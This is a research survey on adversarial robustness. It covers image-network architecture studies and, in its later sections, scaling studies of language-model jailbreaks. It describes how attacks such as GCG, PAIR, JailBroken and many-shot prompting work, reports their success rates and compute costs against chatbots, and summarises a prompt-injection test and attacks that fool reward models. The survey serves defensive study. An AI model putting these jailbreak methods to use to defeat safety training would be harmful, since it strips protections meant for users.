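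WRN-34-R has about as many parameters as WRN-34-12, but its early stages are much wider, so it needs about 19 billion operations per image instead of 9.6 billion. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, retrained both networks with TRADES and got robust accuracies of 53.23% for WRN-34-R and 51.97% for WRN-34-12. A conventional WRN-46-14, which needs about as much computation as WRN-34-R, reached 52.63%. WRN-34-R's advantage is therefore roughly half as large at equal computation as at equal parameter count, although WRN-46-14 needs 128 million parameters to get that close.

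### Deep, narrow networks and better blocks

Huang, Lu and colleagues then looked for a rule that sets depth and width together. They trained more than 1,200 networks and repeated each experiment several times. Among 343 depth layouts and 512 width layouts, the most robust again had a small last stage. On average, the best layouts had blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 and widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1.

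They then held computation fixed and varied the balance between depth and width:

$$r = \frac{D}{D + W}$$

The ratio r is D/(D + W), where D is the total number of blocks in the three stages and W is the sum of the stages' widening factors. Robustness rose with r up to about 0.7 (D:W = 7:3) and then fell quickly. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its r is 12/42, or 0.29. The smallest network built by the new rule has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so its r is 35/50, or 0.7. It was more robust than WRN-70-16, with one fourteenth of the parameters and one eighth of the computation. Because r adds blocks to widening factors, which have no common unit, the value 0.7 applies only to networks of this design.

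Huang, Lu and colleagues also compared block designs. WideResNets use a "basic" block of two 3 × 3 convolutions. A "bottleneck" block reduces the number of channels with a 1 × 1 convolution, applies a 3 × 3 convolution, and then restores the original number. MobileNetV2 uses an "inverted bottleneck", which expands the channels in the middle of the block. The basic block was best in the smaller networks and the bottleneck in the larger ones, while the inverted bottleneck was never best. But even the smallest networks in this test had the depth and widening factors of WRN-28-10, so the test gives little information about phone-sized networks.

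Splitting the bottleneck's 3 × 3 convolution into groups of channels, each passing its output to the next, improved accuracy under PGD more than replacing basic blocks with bottlenecks did. In networks of about 265 million parameters, this accuracy was 56.78% with basic blocks, 57.49% with bottlenecks and 59.48% with the split convolutions. A modified channel-weighting module raised it to 60.48%.

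The combination of the new block and the new proportions is a family called RobustResNets. The table compares them with WideResNets after the same TRADES training on CIFAR-10, without extra data:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 51.66% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 54.42% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.6 | 51.97% |
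| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 | 10.8 | 55.49% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 56.29% |

This comparison is fair on computation as well as parameters, and the smallest RobustResNet still beats the largest WideResNet. Size adds little within each family. WRN-70-16 has seven times the parameters of WRN-28-10 but scores only 1.1 points higher, and RobustResNet-A4 has nearly eight times the parameters of A1 but scores only 1.9 points higher.

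With 500,000 extra images and longer training, RobustResNet-A1 reached 63.70% robust accuracy. Other teams trained WRN-28-10, which has about twice as many parameters, with the same number of extra images and got between 59.53% and 62.80%, depending on the training method. The new design's lead of 0.9 points over the best WRN-28-10 result is smaller than the 3.3-point difference between training methods on WRN-28-10.

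### A fixed budget on ImageNet

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied a similar question with larger images. They trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet. When testing one component at a time, they kept most networks near ResNet-50's 26 million parameters. To reduce computation, they used fast adversarial training with a one-step attack, then retrained the best designs with the usual iterated attack.

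ResNet-50 has four stages, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The best layout under the budget was 5-8-13-1, which raised accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 from 30.43% to 33.33%. A short last stage therefore also helps with larger images and four-stage networks. Making the network deeper and narrower helped too, until training suddenly collapsed. This was catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but loses its resistance to multi-step attacks.

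Inverted bottlenecks lowered robustness, especially in the later stages. Replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape, raised PGD accuracy to 34.07%. But the improvements were not additive. Three changes to the widths gave 31.26%, 32.09% and 32.04% individually, but 31.04% together. Peng and colleagues therefore built their final network one step at a time, keeping only the changes that improved the current network.

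The result, RobArch-S, reached 44.14% under AutoAttack, compared with 34.96% for a ResNet-50 of the same size, trained the same way. A WideResNet-50-2 with 69 million parameters reached only 38.14%. RobArch-L, four times the size of RobArch-S, reached 48.94%. On this evidence, redesigning the network at constant size gained 9.2 points, and then quadrupling its size gained 4.8. However, the budget limited parameters but not computation, and some of the changes, such as downsampling the image later in the network, increase the computation in the early layers.

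The studies disagree about whether squeeze-and-excitation (SE), the channel-weighting module in MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, improves robustness. Adding it to ResNet-50 raised PGD accuracy by 2.2 points in Peng and colleagues' tests. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points and helped only after they added a skip connection around it. In *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of adversarially trained ImageNet networks, SE raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3. Peng and colleagues' result may depend on their fast training or on their use of PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, and nobody has tested SE under all three set-ups.

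### Mobile networks with the same training

On CIFAR-10, a mobile network can match a much larger residual one in robustness. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared a dozen networks that had identical adversarial training, attacking them with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. MobileNetV2, with 2.3 million parameters, kept 45.50% accuracy under attack, compared with 45.35% for ResNet-50, which has ten times as many parameters, and 46.90% for WRN-28-10, which has sixteen times as many. The larger networks' advantage was mostly in clean accuracy, which was 76.79% for MobileNetV2, 79.15% for ResNet-50 and 86.43% for WRN-28-10.

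ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, and there the small networks fall behind. These are some of Peng and colleagues' results with fast adversarial training and a PGD attack at 4/255. The last column gives the share of correct answers that survived:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 41.60% | 21.89% | 53% |
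| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | 48.78% | 26.90% | 55% |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 46.59% | 24.64% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 56.09% | 30.43% | 54% |

The share of correct answers that survive an attack is almost the same for all four networks. MobileNetV2 has lower robust accuracy because it classifies fewer images correctly before the attack, and its correct answers are barely easier to overturn than ResNet-50's. EfficientNet-B0 is more accurate than ResNet-18 both with and without an attack, with less than half the parameters.

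Longer training narrows the gap further. Mao and colleagues trained their convolutional networks for 90 passes through ImageNet and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. EfficientNet-B0 reached 35.06% accuracy under attack and ResNet-50 reached 34.9%, although ResNet-50 was 3.3 points more accurate on clean images. The larger EfficientNet-B3 reached 41.72%, slightly more than ResNet-101's 41.04%. VGG-16 reached only 25.92%, despite having far more parameters than any of these.

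Fast training can also fail completely on a small network. In Peng and colleagues' tests, ShuffleNetV2, another lightweight design, had 49.99% clean accuracy but 0.01% under PGD. This pattern indicates catastrophic overfitting, so the figure reflects a failed training run, not what the design could achieve. Two modern designs trained with the same recipe also scored below MobileNetV2, with 18.49% for Swin-T and 10.51% for ConvNeXt-T. These scores are also a poor guide to what the designs could achieve, since both families are at the top of the ImageNet leaderboard with other training.

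### Rankings that change with the attack

A comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, were mainly studying which spatial frequencies in a picture robust networks rely on. They also trained four networks on seven-step PGD and tested each with several attacks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under 20-step C&W |
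|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 76.67% | 43.12% | 39.78% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.97% | 44.42% | 30.24% |
| EfficientNet | 76.10% | 45.41% | 46.39% |
| WRN-34-10 | 85.85% | 44.45% | 26.58% |

MobileNetV2 and WRN-34-10 are level under PGD, and both are ahead of ResNet-20. Under C&W, ResNet-20 is nearly ten points ahead of MobileNetV2, and WRN-34-10 comes last. Huang, Tao and colleagues judged the networks by PGD and attributed the three larger networks' better scores to their greater capacity. The C&W results would support the opposite conclusion about MobileNetV2 and WRN-34-10.

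The four networks' PGD accuracies span only 2.3 points, a difference too small to be strong evidence. When Huang, Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with different batch sizes, its PGD accuracy varied by 2.6 points, from 41.71% to 44.31%.

The original C&W attack has no fixed budget, so its success rate isn't comparable with PGD's. Huang, Tao and colleagues state a budget of 8/255 for all their attacks, but 26.58% accuracy under C&W is surprisingly low for such a network. The similar WRN-34-12 that Huang, Wang and colleagues trained kept 53.58% under an l-infinity version of C&W at 8/255, and 49.18% under AutoAttack. The changes C&W made to the images were also unusually fragile. Filtering out the highest spatial frequencies raised ResNet-20's accuracy under C&W from 39.78% to 61.06%, but raised its accuracy under PGD by less than a point. The attack probably stopped as soon as it crossed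 the boundary between two classes, possibly outside the stated budget.

The table is weak evidence that EfficientNet is the most robust family or WideResNet the least. It does give good reason not to rank families by one attack, because an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy that can be tight for one design and loose for another. A fair comparison needs a set of attacks such as AutoAttack, but among the comparisons here that include mobile networks, only the one by Mao and colleagues used it.

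Attacks transferred from another network are an even less reliable guide to robustness. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 designs, including MobileNets, EfficientNets, ResNets and vision transformers. They made adversarial examples on four small networks, among them MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, and tested them on eight larger, adversarially trained networks. The budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. The larger networks averaged 48.09% accuracy when the small networks had ordinary training, but 13.16% when the small networks were adversarially trained too. Testing only with examples from ordinarily trained networks would have greatly overestimated the larger networks' robustness.

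### Rankings that change with the recipe

Two laboratories can rank the same designs in opposite orders even when they use the same type of attack. Guo and colleagues searched for robust designs automatically. They adversarially trained a supernet, drew 1,000 smaller networks from it and trained each a little further. Networks with more connections between layers were more robust. They used this finding to build the RobNets, the best of which reached 52.57% accuracy under PGD with 5.5 million parameters, compared with 46.90% for WRN-28-10.

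A larger version, RobNet-large-v2, has almost as many parameters as WRN-28-10 and beat it by 3.4 points. When Huang, Lu and colleagues retrained both with TRADES, WRN-28-10 was ahead by 3.1 points under PGD and 4.2 under AutoAttack. The order reversed even under PGD, so AutoAttack's greater strength can't be the main reason. The RobNet design seems to have suited the training recipe Guo and colleagues used to find it. Their finding about dense connections may also not hold for larger images, since Peng and colleagues added such connections to ResNet-50 and saw almost no benefit on ImageNet.

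Differences in training also complicate comparisons between residual networks and vision transformers. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, ViT-S/16, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, reached 39.20% under AutoAttack, 4.3 points more than the slightly larger ResNet-50. But the transformer was trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and heavier augmentation, and the ResNet for 90 with SGD. Bai and colleagues, who tried to match the training, got 35.50% for a transformer of this size and 35.51% for a ResNet-50 with a smoother activation function. The transformer's score differs by 3.7 points between the two laboratories, nearly as much as its lead over ResNet-50 in Mao and colleagues' results. The gap is wider for the larger Swin-B, for which Mao and colleagues report 47.42% and Peng and colleagues cite an earlier result of 38.61%.

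A redesigned convolutional network can also be more robust than a transformer of the same size. RobArch-S reached 44.14% robust accuracy, compared with 41.78% for XCiT-S12, which was then among the most robust transformers. Both models have 26 million parameters.

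## Does robustness grow with size in language models?

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can change a pixel in an image by 1/255 of the brightness range, but can only change a text by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens.

Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. A small ε usually leaves an image's correct label unchanged, but adding the word "not" to a text can reverse the correct answer, while a spam email with ten tokens of gibberish added to the end is still spam. Researchers therefore limit where and how much the attacker can write, and check separately that the correct answer hasn't changed.

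Without a shared ε, researchers often compare attacks by how much computation each one needs. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, so running a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 tokens takes about 14 trillion operations. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) liken an attack's total computation to the "work factor" in computer security, the effort it takes to break a system.

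Success can mean two different things. An attack on a text classifier succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. An attack on a chatbot is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request, and a second language model judges whether it worked. These are the main attacks in the studies below:

- RandomToken adds random tokens to the end of the prompt and keeps trying new ones.
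- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also adds tokens at the end but uses the model's gradients to choose them, which takes a lot of computation.
- BEAST adds tokens without using gradients.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal.
- JailBroken puts the request into ready-made templates, such as a role play, and is very cheap.

### Size without adversarial training

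The most detailed evidence comes from one project with two published versions. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac et al., 2024) tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same way. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) added Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, more tasks and the BEAST attack.

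They turned most of the models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and fine-tuning them on one task at a time. One task was to recognise spam, and another was to tell whether an IMDB film review was positive. PasswordMatch asked whether two strings were identical, and WordLength asked which of two words was longer. Two harder tasks, Helpful and Harmless, came from people's preferences between chatbot answers. Even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of the unaltered spam examples correctly, so differences between models under attack on that task don't just reflect differences in ability.

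Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task. On the film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on the film reviews and on Harmless, but not on spam.

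Chance explains some of this unevenness. In the 2024 version, Howe and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds and from slightly earlier stages of pretraining, the initial training on general text. Robustness varied as much between these near-identical models as it did with a tenfold increase in size, or more. Comparing two models from one training run each therefore gives weak evidence about the effect of size.

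The clearest trend was in chatbots. Among the safety-trained Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were steadily harder to jailbreak. Howe and colleagues think that larger models learn more from safety training. This is plausible, but on this task they did not compare these models with any that lacked such training.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier studies of larger chatbots, which also disagree. In one, models trained on human feedback became harder for people to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, but models without that training did not. Another found no correlation between size and jailbreak robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. "Many-shot" jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of the model misbehaving, needed fewer examples to work on larger models.

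### Adversarial training on text

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for all model sizes.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation per round and in total. In the 2024 version, for example, eight rounds on a model with 17.6 million parameters gave better robustness than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, with slightly less computation. A small adversarially trained model was also more robust than a large one fine-tuned only on clean data.

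The two versions differ on whether larger models ultimately benefit more. The first reported that larger models' robustness seemed to level off at a higher point. The second found that larger models kept any initial advantage but did not increase it.

The 2024 and 2025 results also differ on the effect of training on a weak attack. In 2024, four rounds of RandomToken training cut GCG's success rate to below 25% against models with more than 100 million parameters, but against smaller models it was still near 70% or higher after ten rounds. Howe and colleagues suggested that this transfer of protection might emerge with size. In the 2025 results, however, small models gained more from RandomToken training than large ones. The fine-tuning and the training mixture both changed between the versions, so the 2024 result was probably specific to its set-up.

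Size did help when the attack came in a different part of the prompt than in training. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks at the end of the prompt, then tested them with the added tokens 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones kept less. None of the models was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning, although this test used only one random seed.

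### When attacker and defender both spend more

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues worked out how much computation GCG needed for a 2% success rate on the spam task after different amounts of adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope s of the line describes the relation

$$\text{attack computation needed} \propto (\text{defence computation})^{s}$$

For every model size, s was below 1. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double its spending whenever the defender did. If it were 0.5, the attacker would have to spend only 1.41 times as much, so an attacker who also doubled its spending would gain an advantage.

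The balance between attack and defence shifted towards the defender as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a large enough model might eventually take more compute than defending it. They are extrapolating from one type of attack and one type of defence. Attacking a larger model also takes more compute partly because every attack has to run the model, even if the model is no harder to fool. Larger Pythia models did take more attack steps to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

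Canale used the project's public data to measure how fast the defender's costs grow. The analysis covers eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and Canale registered the method before looking at the results. The cost B is the total computation spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacked examples, until GCG's success rate falls to 10% or less and stays there at the next check. Accuracy on clean text also had to stay within two points of its starting value. Canale fitted

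$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

On the spam task, α was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute is proportional to N. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it took about 340 times as much compute to pretrain, but only about 33 times as much to defend. The defence used roughly 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

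The exponent was below 1 on all four tasks:

| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval | Cost of defending a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more computation to defend. That computation grows more slowly with model size than the computation needed to build the model.

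The true exponent may be higher than these figures. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, to keep compute similar across sizes, and gradually strengthened the attack during training. The small models therefore spent many rounds on weak attacks, which probably inflated the compute they used and made the growth with size look slower. The four smallest models shared one training recipe, but the exponent estimated from them could lie anywhere between −0.37 and 0.87, too wide a range to settle the matter. The compute needed also appeared to rise faster among the larger models, though this result was not statistically significant. If so, the fitted curve would underestimate the compute needed to defend models beyond 2.6 billion parameters.

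The result also depends on training against a strong attack. For models trained on RandomToken, GCG's success rate never fell below 15% at any size, so no model reached the 10% target and there is no exponent to estimate.

### Costly attacks and cheap ones

GCG takes a lot of computation and needs access to the model's parameters, and most people who jailbreak chatbots use something simpler. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG, PAIR and JailBroken on Qwen2.5 chatbots of three sizes, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with up to ten steps per request. The table shows the average computation, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests, and its success rate after ten steps.

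| Parameters | GCG: computation | GCG: success | PAIR: computation | PAIR: success | JailBroken: computation | JailBroken: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 33.9 | 97% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 38.9 | 97% | 22.8 | 94% |

The GCG attack needed 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest, but JailBroken needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects strongly against attacks that need a lot of computation and hardly at all against those that need little.

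Much of the twentyfold increase comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model. Each GCG step tries 128 candidate changes on the target, so most of its computation grows in proportion to the target's size, which rose about 15-fold. The success rates are better evidence of resistance because they are based on steps instead of operations. They support the same conclusion, falling by 26 points for GCG and five for JailBroken. But ten steps is a short attack, and Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to 128. A longer attack might well have closed the gap between the sizes.

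An attacker can also save compute by preparing an attack on a small model and then using it against a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and used the resulting attacks against the newer Qwen3-8B. Only 15% of the requests succeeded, and more steps raised that rate only slightly, but each step took a fraction of the compute it would have needed on the larger model.

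Training affected JailBroken's success rate more than model size did. Tulu 3's developers released a version from each stage of its training, all with 8 billion parameters. Within ten steps, JailBroken succeeded on every request against the version with only pretraining. Its success rate fell to 50% after fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

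Safety training can also help against one attack and hurt against another. Extra safety training lowered PAIR's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training covered only natural-sounding prompts, whereas GCG produces strings that look like nonsense. Even after that increase, GCG succeeded slightly less often against Qwen3-4B than against the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B.

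### Reward models

Reward models score chatbot answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. This training can favor answers that score well without being good, so a fragile reward model can spoil the training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested three reward models from one series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. None is known to have had adversarial training.

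In most of the tests, the attacker edited a bad answer until it outscored a good one. The edits were simple typing changes, token swaps guided by gradients (HotFlip), or replacements proposed by another language model. In the last test, the attacker inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and succeeded if the score rose.

| Parameters | Typing changes | Gradient-guided swaps | Model-proposed replacements | Inserted sentence |
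|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model, with 3 billion parameters, was the hardest to fool with edits, and the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. Inserted sentences rarely worked, but they worked most often on the largest model. There was only one model of each size, so the middle-sized model's advantage could be luck. The largest was also built on a slightly different release of Meta's Llama language model than the other two. Still, the results rule out a steady gain in robustness with size in this series, even though the larger models were better at judging answers.

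Adversarial training again made more difference than size. In Tamber and colleagues' own 3-billion-parameter reward model, strong training against gradient-guided swaps lowered that attack's success rate from 95.3% to 42.0%. Training against edits gave little reliable protection against inserted sentences, so the model needed separate training against those.

They also showed that a short attack can easily make a model look more robust than it is. After adversarial training, a model that ranks passages by relevance seemed well protected, since a 128-step attack fooled it only 9.28% of the time. An attack with 512 steps and a broader search at each step fooled it 78.01% of the time.

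### A proof for a simplified model

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that larger models are more robust. The argument concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In the paper's setting, each task is to predict a number from a list of d other numbers, using a linear rule the model must infer from N examples.

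The attacker doesn't edit the prompt. Instead, it shifts the distribution from which the tasks come by a distance of up to ρ, so that the model faces tasks unlike those it would normally meet. If R₀ is the model's error without a shift, its worst-case error R satisfies

$$R \le R_0 + C_1\, \rho \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\, \frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where m is the number of values that each of the model's attention units works with, and serves as the measure of capacity. Quadrupling m halves the first penalty, so for the same increase in error the model can tolerate about twice the shift. From this, Zhang and colleagues derive their main claim, that the safe value of ρ grows with the square root of m.

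But the second penalty doesn't shrink as m grows, so the bound gives this growth only while the first penalty is larger. Zhang and colleagues set C₂ to one half. With 100 examples and a tolerated increase in error of 1, the second penalty alone reaches that limit at ρ = √20 (about 4.5). More capacity can't extend the guarantee beyond that point, although more examples can.

Zhang and colleagues checked the main steps with Lean, a proof assistant, so the bound follows from its premises. But they assume the most important point, that larger models respond more smoothly to changes in the task. The factor √(d/m) comes from an assumption about how the model's sensitivity scales with m. Their lemma on sensitivity should establish this scaling, but its limit depends on the number of examples and the noise, not on m.

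In experiments on synthetic regression tasks with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerated shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted square root. Larger models also needed fewer extra examples to make up for a given shift.

The theory covers a model with a single layer of simplified, linear attention and none of the other layers of a real language model. Its tasks follow a bell-curve distribution, and no attacker searches for a harmful prompt. This leaves out a lot, including many-shot jailbreaks, in which the attacker exploits a larger model's skill at learning from examples.

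Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters by giving them a few labelled examples, some with the wrong label. They measured the largest share of wrong labels at which a model's accuracy stayed above 70%. With four examples, the Qwen2.5 chatbots gave these results:

| Parameters | Tolerated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.37 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.40 |
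| 3 billion | 0.60 |
| 7 billion | 0.57 |

The model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its greater depth, with 36 layers instead of 28, but in another family a model with 24 layers tolerated fewer wrong labels than one with 12. A model that is still right when most of its examples are wrong is probably ignoring them and relying on what it had already learned. This robustness is useful, but the theory of learning from examples doesn't explain it. Across all 21 models, tolerance correlated strongly with accuracy on correct examples. This is partly a result of how tolerance is measured, because a model that starts below 70% accuracy scores close to zero whatever its size.

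### More computation while answering

A model can also use more computation without more parameters. By the formula 2NL, writing twice as many tokens takes about as much computation as doubling the parameters. Reasoning models do this by writing a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

Zaremba and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's models harder to attack. According to the summary in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, they told a model to ignore text between two markers, and an attacker wrote text there to make it produce a chosen output. As the model reasoned for longer, the success rates of several attacks fell towards zero. Longer reasoning helped much less against altered images. Images made to fool a different model fooled OpenAI's o1-v 46% of the time, and still 39% with the most reasoning shown.

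This fits the finding that extra computation helps mainly when a model can still follow instructions on attacked inputs. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* tested that condition with three vision-language models of similar design but different amounts of adversarial training. Each had to describe a picture without being influenced by the text in it, while PGD altered the picture to make the model output an insulting sentence. The attacker's loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce that sentence, so a higher loss means a more robust model. For the model with the most adversarial training, adding an explicit warning to the prompt raised the loss after 300 attack steps from 12.4 to 21.1. For the model with a moderate amount, the loss rose only from 7.0 to 7.2. For the model with none, the warning reduced robustness, and the attack succeeded.

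The same pattern appeared in InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters. Longer reasoning did little to make it more robust against altered images. After adversarial fine-tuning of only the part that processes images, longer reasoning helped significantly, although the model was no larger.

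## Useful features and robust features are different things

A network's robust accuracy doesn't show which features of the image it uses. In the influential paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary networks are easy to fool at least partly because they use patterns that really do predict the label, including some that people can't see. Before that, many researchers had treated adversarial examples as a flaw in the trained network, perhaps a result of overfitting.

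The argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label.
2. Image datasets contain patterns that predict the label, in new images as well as in the training set, but that a small change to the image can reverse.
3. Ordinarily trained networks therefore learn to use these fragile patterns along with sturdier ones.
4. An attacker can reverse the fragile patterns, and with them the network's answer, without changing anything a person would notice.

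Step 1 follows from how ordinary training works. Steps 2 and 3 are claims about real images and networks, so they need to be tested by experiment. Step 4 follows if the network gives the fragile patterns enough weight. If the argument holds, a network can be easy to fool even though nothing went wrong in its training. It would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since separately trained networks would learn similar fragile patterns.

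### Usefulness and robust usefulness

The definitions are simplest with two classes, which have the labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct label, so its average measures how well the feature predicts. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change to each input:

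$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average under attack is negative, so it then points more to the wrong label than to the right one.

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features, whose sign is the predicted label. The simplest training loss for such a classifier is

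$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\, \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]$$

This loss depends on a feature only through its usefulness, E[y f(x)], so two equally useful features lower the loss equally, even if one is far easier to change. Losses used in practice are more complicated, but in ordinary training they too depend only on unaltered inputs. In adversarial training, by contrast, relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss.

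### Two features and one attack

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the more useful feature is the less robust one. Feature A is a single input that equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Feature B is the average of 100 noisy inputs, each with mean 0.3y and variance 1. Each noisy input's sign matches the label only 62% of the time. Averaging cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so feature B has the correct sign 99.9% of the time.

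If an attacker shifts every input by 0.6 against the label, the mean of B moves from 0.3y to −0.3y, which is three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. Where A was correct, it moves from y to 0.4y and keeps its sign.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered inputs | 95% | 99.9% |
| Correct after the shift | 95% | 0.1% |
| Usefulness, E[y f(x)] | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The same average after the shift | 0.30 | −0.95 |

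Feature B is more useful, but feature A is the robust one. A network that comes to rely on B through ordinary training has learned something true about the data, and more data would only confirm it.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on data like these. A is wrong on 5% of examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four fifths of those examples right, which it can do only by using the noisy features to override A. The attacker can take an example on which A is right and shift the noisy features against the label. The result looks just like an example on which A is wrong, so the classifier overrides A and makes a mistake at least four fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%.

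This trade-off is built into the example and doesn't follow from the definitions. Ilyas and colleagues describe other data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

Real data can behave like the example. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way gave weight even to inputs only weakly correlated with the label. When they kept only the inputs with fairly strong correlations, ordinary training produced a robust classifier. Adding the weaker inputs back raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

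Whether a feature is robust also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Suppose one measurement of an object has mean 3y and standard deviation 3, and another has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1. The first gives the correct label 84% of the time, and the second does so 98% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 0.33 and 20. For a typical object with y = +1, the score is 0.33 × 3 + 20 × 0.2, or about 5. Lowering the second measurement by 0.4 reduces the score to about −3.

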